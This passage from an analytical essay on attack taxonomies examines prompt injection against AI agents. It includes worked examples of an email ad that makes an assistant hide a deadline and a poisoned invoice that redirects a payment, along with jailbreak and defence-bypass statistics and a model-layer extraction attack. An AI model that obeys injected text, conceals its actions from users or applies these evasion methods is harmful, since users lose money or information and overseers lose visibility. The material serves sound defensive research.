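Hu and colleagues put more trust in a defence that does not depend on the model's history. Whatever the trigger, their backdoor does harm only when the agent runs a command, so they recommend checking each command before it runs, asking a person to confirm risky ones and giving the agent as few permissions as possible. Limiting permissions is also a standard defence against prompt injection, which the Berkeley scheme puts on the other side of the influence axis.

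## Prompt injection: instructions that arrive as data

A prompt injection attacker needs no access to training data and no account on the service under attack. Sending an email is often enough. Suppose a user asks an assistant to check an inbox for anything urgent, and one of the messages is a fake advertisement containing instructions for the assistant. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, used this scenario in a public competition to hijack agents.

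### One attack, step by step

1. The company behind the assistant writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that begin every conversation. It also gives the assistant tools for reading mail and for marking messages as read.
2. The user asks for the urgent emails.
3. The model requests the contents of the inbox. Ordinary software fetches the messages, including the fake advertisement, and adds them to the context.
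4. The advertisement tells the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and to leave it out of the summary. The model responds by requesting that change.
5. The software marks the email as read, because the assistant has permission to do so.
6. The model writes a summary that omits the deadline. The user sees only the summary and misses the deadline.

The model's input has three parts, x = (s, u, d), where s is the system prompt, u is the user's request and d is the retrieved data. In prompt injection, the attacker controls only d, and usually only one message within it. A spammer, by contrast, writes the whole message that the filter classifies, and a person attempting a jailbreak writes u. Software can add labels to mark where each part begins, but the labels are also tokens in the single sequence that the model receives.

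In step 4, the model only writes a request. The surrounding application controls whether the request is carried out, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. A defender can therefore try to stop the attack at step 4, by making the model ignore the advertisement, or at step 5, by making the software reject the request.

### From a Twitter bot to Bing

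Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, when told to translate a text, could instead obey an instruction in the text. In September 2022, Willison proposed calling this prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), and warned that companies were already building products by pasting strangers' text into prompts.

A real case followed within days. A recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet mentioning remote work, and people began adding instructions to their tweets. The bot revealed its standing instructions and, in one reply, threatened to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, lists the episode as the hijacking of a GPT-3-based bot. The damage was slight because the bot could only tweet. It also had no separate user,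 since its input consisted of the startup's instructions and a stranger's tweet.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, then studied instructions from someone other than the user. They found that text on a web page, invisible to a human reader, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user opened the chat beside that page. They named this indirect prompt injection and described what it might do to assistants with more access. For example, an email could tell an assistant to forward it to other people, and so spread like a computer worm.

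### The case for calling it exploratory

The simplest placement rests on three premises.

1. An attack is exploratory if it leaves training alone and exploits errors that the trained model already makes.
2. The fake advertisement changes no training data, and the model's weights are the same before and after the attack.
3. Obeying the advertisement is an error, because the user did not ask for it.

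The attack is therefore exploratory, and the exploratory game needs little adjustment. The attacker's procedure A(eval) now chooses only d, while other people supply s and u. If y is the set of actions the user's request permits, the cost is one point whenever the model takes an action outside y.

The competition's scoring worked in much the same way. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply concealed it. The organisers chose the harmful action in advance and made sure no user would want it.

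The third premise is less secure outside a competition. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, and so wants the agent to follow instructions it finds in the data. "Send Ben the sales figures" is a legitimate instruction if the user wrote it in the to-do list, and an attack if a stranger wrote it in an advertisement. The wording is identical, so a filter that uses only d can't distinguish the two. Whether the instruction is an attack depends on what the user asked for and who wrote the text.

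Costa and colleagues make part of this precise by defining data independence. A task is data independent if the same sequence of actions, including the final reply, would properly complete it whatever the data contain. Emptying a spam folder is data independent, because the same command works for any messages. Completing a to-do list and summarising an inbox are data dependent. If the data change the agent's actions in a data-independent task, that is a sign that something has gone wrong, but a data-dependent task requires some such changes.

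Labelling prompt injection as exploratory also suggests a weak defence, because Barreno and colleagues' main proposal against exploratory attacks was to hide information about the classifier. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names from participants, who still succeeded against every model. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. Participants could reuse what had worked elsewhere, which may exaggerate how easily attacks transfer, but a real attacker can do the same.

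### The case for calling it causative in effect

A causative attack matters because the attacker's data changes how the system handles other people's input. Text in a model's context has this effect too, since the advertisement changes how the assistant treats the email about the deadline. If we classify attacks by their effect on behaviour, prompt injection looks causative even though the weights stay fixed. Greshake and colleagues noted a similarity to backdoor attacks, although prompt injection requires less skill and almost no control over the model.

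This argument is too broad because it would make nearly every attack causative. Everything in the context, including an ordinary question, affects what a language model does next, so the influence axis would no longer distinguish between attacks. It is more useful to distinguish effects that end with the conversation from effects that outlast it. The fake advertisement has no further influence once the software clears the context, but some systems store what they read.

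Many companies connect a model to a searchable collection of documents, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. The system's answer to a request u is

f(u) = M(s, u, R(X, u)),

where X is the collection, R is the search that picks out relevant documents, and M is the model. An attacker who adds a document to X changes the function f for everyone who later asks a related question. NIST cites one attack, PoisonedRAG, that plants text so that particular questions get the attacker's answers, and another, Phantom, that can serve several aims with a single planted document.

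This has the form of the causative game. The attacker alters X, the system turns X into f, and other people's requests then produce the harm. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels each new item by comparing it with stored examples, so adding an example to the store is training. SpamBayes comes close to this, because most of what it has learned is counts of the words in past mail. Barreno and colleagues therefore had little reason to distinguish what a system has learned from what it has stored.

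The difference matters to a defender, though, because deleting a poisoned document from the collection removes its influence at once, while removing its influence from a model's weights can mean training the model again. The RONI defence, which tests each new example before the model learns from it, would also need much less computation here, since adding a document to the collection involves no retraining. It would probably still miss a document aimed at one particular question, because the defender's test questions may not include that one. RONI missed most of the focused attack on SpamBayes for the same reason.

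Agents with a memory raise the same problem. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch a supplier's invoice and remember the details. The invoice contains the attacker's bank account number and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice from the day before. If the agent reads the stored invoice while planning, the instruction can change the plan. Even if the plan is correct, the agent may send the money to the attacker's account. The attacker does nothing on Tuesday, just as the sender of a dictionary attack does nothing once the filter has trained.

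A stored injection is thus exploratory if the learner is the model, and causative if the learner is the whole system with its memory. The Berkeley definitions do not settle which to use. The attack is fully specified but fits both categories about equally well, so the scheme fails even the mild requirement that each attack should have one clear category. Calling every such attack "poisoning" does not help much. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* objects that the word covers pre-training data, document collections, tool descriptions and memory, which need different protection. It lists measures such as removing duplicates and testing for backdoors for pre-training data, and approved sources, checks that documents are still current, and separating users' memories for retrieval and memory.

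### What NIST added

NIST sorts attacks on generative AI partly by which of four capabilities the attacker has. Training data control and model control are close to the causative side of the Berkeley scheme, though model control goes further by letting the attacker change the weights directly. The other two split the exploratory side into separate capabilities. Query access lets an attacker send prompts to the model, and resource control lets an attacker modify documents, web pages or other material that the model takes in while running.

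In the three-part input, query access means control over u and resource control means control over d. The Berkeley scheme does not make this distinction, which would have made little sense for a spam filter because it receives only one message to classify. The distinction matters for language models partly because the victim changes. NIST notes that indirect prompt injection often harms the model's own user.

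The distinction may also matter for how often attacks succeed. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI found that about 0.05% of attacks sent directly through chat succeeded against its model GPT-5.6 Sol. When the instructions arrived in material that an agent was processing, the average success rate was 3.77%. The two tests used different attacks, so the channel may not explain the whole difference. But a single score for "exploratory" attacks on this model would hide the higher success rate of instructions that arrive as data.

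Resource control does not record how long the attacker's text stays in the system, so it covers both a web page that an agent reads once and a document that stays in a company's collection for months. The cryptography-based classification described earlier is better here because it records whether an attack's effect lasts.

### Is it like SQL injection?

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. SQL injection is possible when a website builds a command by pasting in text a visitor has typed, such as a username. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, perhaps deleting a table of customers. The standard protection is the parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never treats that text as part of the command.

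Willison thought the parallel with SQL injection was obvious and hoped for a similar solution, parameterised prompts, in which a developer would send a language model its instructions and its data separately. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already accepted "instruction" and "input" separately and still obeyed instructions in the input. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the current architecture of language models.

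NIST makes the same comparison. It attributes many of the weaknesses of language model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and calls this similar to the flaw behind SQL injection.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argued that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads security engineers to expect an equivalent fix. A database engine processes commands and data differently, so a parameterised query can enforce a boundary that already exists. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such boundary. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, or they can mark which text is data, but David C describes these methods as attempts to add the distinction to a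 technology that lacks it.

This is more a judgement about likely engineering progress than a proof. David C writes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and Willison limited his pessimism to current architectures. The disagreement with NIST is also smaller than the NCSC article's title suggests, because NIST compares the causes of the two problems while David C compares the remedies. NIST does not promise a complete fix either, and suggests that designers assume injection can succeed whenever a model reads untrusted material.

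### The case for calling it a confused deputy

David C recommends treating the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts an idea from computer security. Hardy (1988) illustrated that idea in *The Confused Deputy* with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that could write debugging information to a file they named. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, and Tymshare had given it permission to write to the directory that held the statistics file. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

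Hardy blamed the loss on the compiler acting with authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, with no way to specify which it was using. Similarly, the email assistant has the user's authority to manage the mailbox and uses that authority for a stranger who has none. The argument for this third placement is that this misuse of authority is the decisive fact about the attack, rather than a change in learning or a mistake in classification.

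Hardy also asked when the compiler's code had become wrong. The code was correct when first written, and it became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to the directory. Similarly, an assistant that can only summarise email may become dangerous when its developer adds a tool for sending it, even though the model is unchanged.

One objection is that Hardy's compiler did its usual job with the wrong file, whereas the fake advertisement gives the assistant a new instruction and makes it do something the user never asked for. Hardy's remedy relies on this difference. He proposed capabilities, each of which identifies a file and authorises the program to write to it. The compiler would hold Tymshare's capability for the statistics file and use the customer's capability for the debugging output. The customer has no capability for the billing file, so the attack would fail.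 This works because the compiler's programmers can write code that always uses the right capability for each job. If a language model held several capabilities, injected text could make it use the wrong one. David C therefore calls such a model inherently confusable and wants safeguards outside it.

Tuesday's invoice is closer to Hardy's case than the fake advertisement is. The agent can carry out exactly the plan the user intended, obey no hidden instruction, and still pay the wrong account. The term "confused deputy" covers both attacks, but "injection" fits the invoice attack poorly because the attacker only has to supply a number.

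Hardy's idea of the confused deputy fits less well when the agent has no special authority to abuse. Greshake and colleagues warned that injected text could make a search assistant give a false summary or hide certain sources, neither of which is a privileged action. Counting the user's trust in the assistant as the authority being abused stretches Hardy's idea, which concerned permissions that a computer can check. The idea also doesn't cover the attacker's goal, so a defender still needs categories like integrity and privacy to describe the harm.

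### How often agents obey

Dziemian and colleagues' competition is one of the largest public tests. The security company Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. The competition had 18 scenarios for agents with various software tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply showed no sign of it. The organisers added the second requirement because users tend to read only the reply.

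The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of them succeeded, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all. Successes grew in proportion to attempts until the end, so the participants had not run out of attacks that worked.

Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a stranger sending an email would normally have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their figures as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026.

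Developers now publish their own tests in system cards, which accompany new models. The table gives some results for versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic, those for Opus 4.6 from a VentureBeat report on the system card, and those for Opus 4.8 from a later VentureBeat report. "Safeguards" are protections that Anthropic adds around the model.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
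|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser | Attacker combines many techniques | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer screen | 1 | 17.8% | |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

The tests differ too much to rank the models. For instance, Opus 4.8 looks more vulnerable than Opus 4.6 in coding tests, but it faced an attacker that adapted to its responses. The results do show that an attack's success depends heavily on the setting and on how many times the attacker tries. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The actual figure was 78.6%, which suggests that some targets resisted every attempt while others were easy to attack.

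Newer results are much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. VentureBeat had reported an attack success rate of about 31% for Opus 4.8 in 129 browser environments before safeguards. In a broader Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, says that test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks and replaced an older one on which Claude models had almost reached the top score.

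These results weaken the view that training and filtering can achieve little, but they don't show that the problem has gone away. Zero successes in 129 independent scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and a defence that stops known attacks may fail against one designed to beat it. A 2% rate may be tolerable for an assistant that drafts replies, but it is worrying for one that handles payments, since an attacker can send thousands of emails at almost no cost.

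### Restricting what untrusted text can do

Some researchers have stopped relying on the model to resist prompt injection. They assume that untrusted text may take over any model that reads it, and they design the rest of the system to limit the consequences.

One influential design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. As Girrens and Wang explain, a privileged model receives the user's request but none of the retrieved data, and translates the request into a program. A second, quarantined model extracts what the program needs from emails or web pages, but it cannot change the program. Each piece of data also carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Debenedetti and colleagues call these records capabilities, though they are labels on data, unlike the capabilities in Hardy's proposal, which are keys to particular files.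 Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the records against a policy for that tool.

Under such a design, a program for the request about urgent emails might fetch the inbox, have the quarantined model summarise it and show the result. The program has no step that marks messages as read, and the fake advertisement cannot add one. The advertisement might still cause the quarantined model to leave the deadline out of the summary, because that model is as vulnerable to injection as before. But the email about the deadline would stay unread in the inbox, where the user might notice it.

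A fixed program does not by itself protect the payment on Tuesday, because the program has to read the account number from the invoice, and the attacker chose that number. Only a policy requiring the payee to come from a trusted source, such as the user's list of suppliers, would stop the transfer. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's protection therefore depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

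FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, labels data with how far the system can trust it and who may see it. When the agent combines several pieces of data, the result gets the lowest level of trust and the strictest limit on who may see it among them. If a stranger's email enters the context of the model that chooses the agent's actions, the whole context becomes untrusted, and a fixed rule can block any attempt to email someone outside the company. The rule works even if nothing in the system recognises the email as an attack.

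If every email made the context untrusted, the agent could do very little afterwards. FIDES therefore stores risky text in variables, so the main model can pass "message 3" to a tool without reading it. When the task requires a fact from the message, a quarantined model reads the message and answers in a restricted format that leaves little room for new instructions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks in which tool results contain injected instructions. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the set. With the policy checks switched off, attacks succeeded against the same models, so the protection came from the rules about what the agent could do and not from more robust models.

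With the policies switched off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3% compared with a basic agent. With the policies enforced on both agents, however, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent when using OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16% more with the reasoning model o1, because hiding risky text let it take more actions.

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, is stricter and extends the protection to memory. The planning model makes one complete plan for each request and never receives the results of its tools. It can be told that the memory contains an invoice from the supplier, but not what the invoice contains. If the plan would let untrusted data control a sensitive action, the system rejects it and does not allow a second try. Under one standard attack, none of the injections succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded on a version that Girrens and Wang extended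 to several requests in a row. But the checks made SPA much less useful. On AgentDojo it completed 53.0% of tasks without them and 29.0% with them, and on the extended version the share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

Girrens and Wang attribute most of this loss to legitimate tasks that depend on outside information. Paying a genuine invoice, for example, means sending money to an account named in a document someone else wrote. The label shows that the account number came from outside, but not whether it is correct.

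### Which scheme helps a defender

Prompt injection is exploratory on the Berkeley influence axis, so the owner of the email assistant cannot stop it by screening the training data. The axis is of little further use here because jailbreaks are exploratory too. CaMeL, FIDES and SPA all treat the user's request as the trusted part of the input, and Girrens and Wang explicitly exclude attacks by the user. A design that is highly effective against a stranger's email may therefore do nothing about a user who asks for forbidden content.

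The security violation axis is more useful. Preventing a leak requires labels that track who may see the data, while preventing a wrongful payment requires labels that track whether the data is trustworthy. These two kinds of label correspond fairly well to privacy and integrity. These systems have no label for availability, although NIST lists injections that attack it by wasting an agent's time or telling it not to use its search tool.

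Defenders can use NIST's concept of resource control to identify which part of the input to distrust, and the confused deputy to examine what permissions the agent holds while it reads that part. Together, the two concepts lead designers to ask what whoever wrote the text could do without the agent's help. David C endorses a similar rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has.

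Applied literally, the rule would block useful actions as well as attacks. A stranger who sends an advertisement has no permission to mark the user's mail as read, so the rule blocks that attack. But the stranger also has no permission to read the user's other mail, so an assistant with only a stranger's privileges could not summarise the inbox. Someone has to decide which actions to allow after the assistant has read untrusted text, and the decision will differ between a summary on the user's own screen and a bank transfer. Many systems ask the user to approve risky actions one by one, but Costa and colleagues warn that this leads to confirmation fatigue and gives attackers a person to deceive instead.

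## What the attacker knows about the model

The Berkeley taxonomy has no axis for the attacker's knowledge. Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows a lot. Battista Biggio, Fabio Roli and others at the University of Cagliari later divided the attacker's knowledge into parts, so that they could test a classifier against attackers who know different amounts about it.

### Perfect, limited and zero knowledge

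In the version that Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, give, an attacker's knowledge is

θ = (D, X, f, w),

where D is the training data, X is the set of features the classifier uses (for a spam filter, perhaps which words occur), f is the learning algorithm and w is the parameters that training produced.

- With **perfect knowledge**, the attacker has all four. This is the white-box case.
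- With **limited knowledge**, the attacker typically knows X and f but not D or w. Some attackers don't know f either.
- With **zero knowledge**, the attacker has only estimates of all four, but can send queries and see the classifier's labels or scores. This is the black-box case.

An attacker who lacks w can train a surrogate for the target. A spammer might collect mail similar to the real filter's training data, train a private filter on it, and rewrite an advertisement until it passes the private filter. The spammer then sends the result to the real filter, hoping it makes the same mistake. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) advised labelling the surrogate's training data with the target's answers where possible, because the surrogate is supposed to imitate the target.

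"Zero knowledge" is an exaggeration, as Biggio and Roli admit. The attacker at least knows what the classifier is for, and so roughly what data and features it uses. For example, if a malware detector watches what programs do when they run, adding code that never runs will not fool it, and an attacker has to know or discover that.

Perfect knowledge is rare in practice. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, assumes it anyway to set an upper bound on the damage an attacker could do. The bound depends on the assumption that extra knowledge makes an attacker stronger. Papernot and colleagues state this assumption explicitly when they call an insider with access to an intrusion detector's model "strictly" stronger than an eavesdropper who sees only network traffic.

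### Counting queries

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, had already objected that real attackers rarely have perfect knowledge. They measured how hard a classifier is to evade by how many queries an attacker needs. Their spammer can submit any message and learn whether the filter passes it. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and wants a message that passes while staying close to b, the ideal sales pitch. Using message x instead of b costs the spammer

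a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − bᵢ|,

where xᵢ and bᵢ are the values of feature i in the two messages, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature. Removing the product's name, for example, would cost more than removing most other words.

Lowd and Meek call a class of filters learnable if some procedure always finds the passing message with the lowest penalty for the attacker, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A weaker version accepts any passing message whose penalty is at most k times the lowest, for a fixed k. If the lowest-penalty message changes five words and each change adds 1 to the penalty, k = 2 allows up to ten changes.

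They proved results for linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence from each feature, as many spam filters do. When features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change that evades the filter. When features are only present or absent, even finding out whether one feature affects the result is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast procedure that always works. But if all changes count equally, the attacker can still evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. An attacker can therefore evade a filter efficiently while knowing only part of how it works. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended this to a broader family of classifiers, where an attacker may need exponentially many queries to map the whole decision boundary but not to find a small change that gets past it.

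The number of queries is still a useful measure for language models, but the cost function is harder to apply. A spammer's changes weaken an advertisement, whereas someone attempting a jailbreak may not care how the prompt is worded. Queries are also harder to make when a company serves the model, because it can charge for them, limit them and look for suspicious patterns. An attacker who has downloaded the model pays only for computing time, and nobody else sees the attempts.

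### What there is to know about a language model

Many developers keep their models on their own computers and let customers send text through an application programming interface (API). The table compares what an attacker can know about such a model and about an open-weight one. The last three rows are not in Biggio and Roli's list.

| | Model served through an API | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
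| Training data | General kind known, exact contents usually secret | Often the same |
| Features | Text, split into tokens | The same, with the exact method of splitting |
| Learning algorithm | Broad outline | Architecture known, training procedure often only in outline |
| Parameters | Hidden | Known |
| System prompt, tools and external filters | Hidden unless they leak or the operator publishes them | Hidden if another company runs the model |
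| Updates | Possible without notice | None to a downloaded copy |
| Output probabilities | Whatever the API reports | All of them |

An attacker with an open-weight model often lacks the training data, and so does not have perfect knowledge. This hardly matters for a jailbreak, because the training data affects the model's answers only through the parameters, which the attacker has. The data would matter more to someone who wanted to extract private records from it.

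The system prompt, tools and filters belong to the application around the model. If a company builds a customer-service agent on an open-weight model, attackers have white-box knowledge of the model but only black-box knowledge of the application. For prompt injection, knowledge of the application may matter more, because attackers cannot learn from the weights which tools the agent has.

An attacker's knowledge of a model can go out of date when the model is updated. In 2023, when users suspected that OpenAI's models were getting worse, Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI said that the models behind the API did not change without notice. Willison pointed out that this did not cover ChatGPT, which probably changed more often. A downloaded copy does not change, so an attacker can practise on it for as long as necessary, though a company running the same model can still change its prompt or filters.

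The list also leaves out feedback. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) had treated the classifier's answers to queries as a separate component of knowledge, but Biggio and Roli's θ does not include them. An outsider attacking a model through an API learns about it mostly from feedback. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers partly by feedback: some have the whole model, some see its answers with probabilities attached, and some see only its text.

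### Extracting part of a production model

Output probabilities can reveal more than a developer intends. To choose the next token, a language model first turns its prompt p into a list of h numbers, g(p), and then computes

z = W g(p),

where W is the model's final layer, a table of parameters with l rows and h columns. The result z gives a score to each of the l tokens in the model's vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the scores can't vary freely. If h were 2 and l were 3, every list of three scores would lie on one flat plane, however many prompts the attacker tried.

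In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact to attack OpenAI's models, with the company's permission. They found h, also called the model's width, by collecting scores for many prompts and counting the independent directions among them. They also recovered W from the same scores, up to an unknown h-by-h transformation. OpenAI's API reported probabilities for only a few top tokens, but its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers combined these two features to work out the remaining scores.

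| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, had independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. They also showed that output probabilities can reveal certain kinds of model update, so users may be able to detect an unannounced update if the API returns enough information.

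Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies in December 2023. According to their blog post of the same title (2024), Google changed its API first and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited how customers could combine logit bias with output probabilities, which made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Some customers learned of OpenAI's change when things stopped working, and they compared notes in a thread on the company's forum, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not exposed to this attack.

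The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it, because the calculations there are not linear. But the attack fits the knowledge scale poorly, because Biggio and Roli's θ describes what an attacker knows at the start, and this attacker gained the knowledge through the attack. Papernot and colleagues' idea of confidentiality covers a model's parameters as well as its training data, so by their terms the extraction was itself a confidentiality attack. It could also be the first step of another attack, so one attacker may move up the scale during a campaign.

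### Does knowing more help?

Knowing more can't lower the highest success rate that an attacker could achieve, because an attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge. Experiments can't measure that maximum, though. They measure how well particular attackers do, and an attacker who knows less may be more skilled.

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, compared experienced human testers, who had only a chat window, with six automated attacks, two of which had full access to the model's weights. Up to three testers attempted each of 240 harmful requests, with at most 30 minutes per tester. Each target was a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, protected by one of four defences.

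On the three defences that Li and colleagues could test with both human and automated attacks, people succeeded on a larger share of requests than all six automated attacks combined, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. On the fourth, a commercial system called CYGNET, people succeeded 70.4% of the time. CYGNET's developers had reported no successes for either white-box or black-box automated attacks. The set-ups differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a white-box test that finds no successful attacks doesn't set an upper bound on what attackers can do.

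The people had advantages too, so the study does not show that the weights were useless. They could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks had one turn, and about 92% of the successful conversations used more than one turn. Li and colleagues also urge caution about the comparison.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

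| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% or more |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
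| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because the tests differed. The filters also faced an attacker who could see their confidence scores, which an outsider might not be able to do. The choice of model also affected the results. Against GPT-5 Mini, the automated search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting.

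A defence that stops only some attacks can still increase the number of queries that the others need. The search always succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, after a median of 13 queries. PIGuard lowered the success rate to 71% and raised the median for the successful attacks to 46. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Two of the experiments give more direct evidence about the value of knowing the model. Against RPO, an attack that used the model's gradients, which only a white-box attacker can compute, succeeded 96% of the time, while one that learned from the model's outputs succeeded 98% of the time. Full access gave no visible advantage against RPO, though both attacks succeeded so often that there was little room for a difference.

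Knowledge did help the attacker against MELON. This defence runs an agent a second time with a harmless substitute request, and if the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON treats that as a sign of injection. It works best if the attacker does not know about the second run. Against the same model, the same automated search raised its success rate from 76% to 95% once it had a full description of MELON. This is the cleanest comparison of the set because only the attacker's knowledge changed, and the added knowledge was about the defence around the model.

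Even an attacker with complete knowledge would achieve little against some designs. CaMeL, for example, fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text, and this protection doesn't depend on secrecy. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems because the team's attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but they could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt.

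The competition and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while a single run of the search, with up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 69%. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. People as a group clearly did better than the search, but the best individual beat it by only about two scenarios, and participants did not put equal effort into each one.

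This result is some evidence about skill, but it can't show whether having the model's weights helps an attacker, because neither side had them. If automated search overtakes people, that won't show that white-box access has become valuable either, because the search works from the model's responses.

### Weak optimisation

Defenders of the old assumption can reply that white-box attacks on language models do badly because researchers don't yet know how to use the weights. In image recognition, gradients show how to nudge each pixel, and simple programs that follow them find errors far better than people do. Text can't be adjusted so finely, because an attacker has to replace whole tokens, and a small change in wording can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, one of the two white-box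 methods that Li and colleagues tested, makes about 256,000 queries to the model to find one such string. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on text "still unreliable".

The Cagliari researchers anticipated part of this problem. Biggio and Roli class an attacker who knows the learning algorithm but cannot feasibly optimise against it as having limited knowledge, because that attacker also has to work with a surrogate. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) does the same. Their scale therefore measured, to some extent, the knowledge an attacker can use. On that reading, someone who downloads a language model but can't search its inputs effectively has limited knowledge, and the results from 2024 and 2025 do not contradict the scale.

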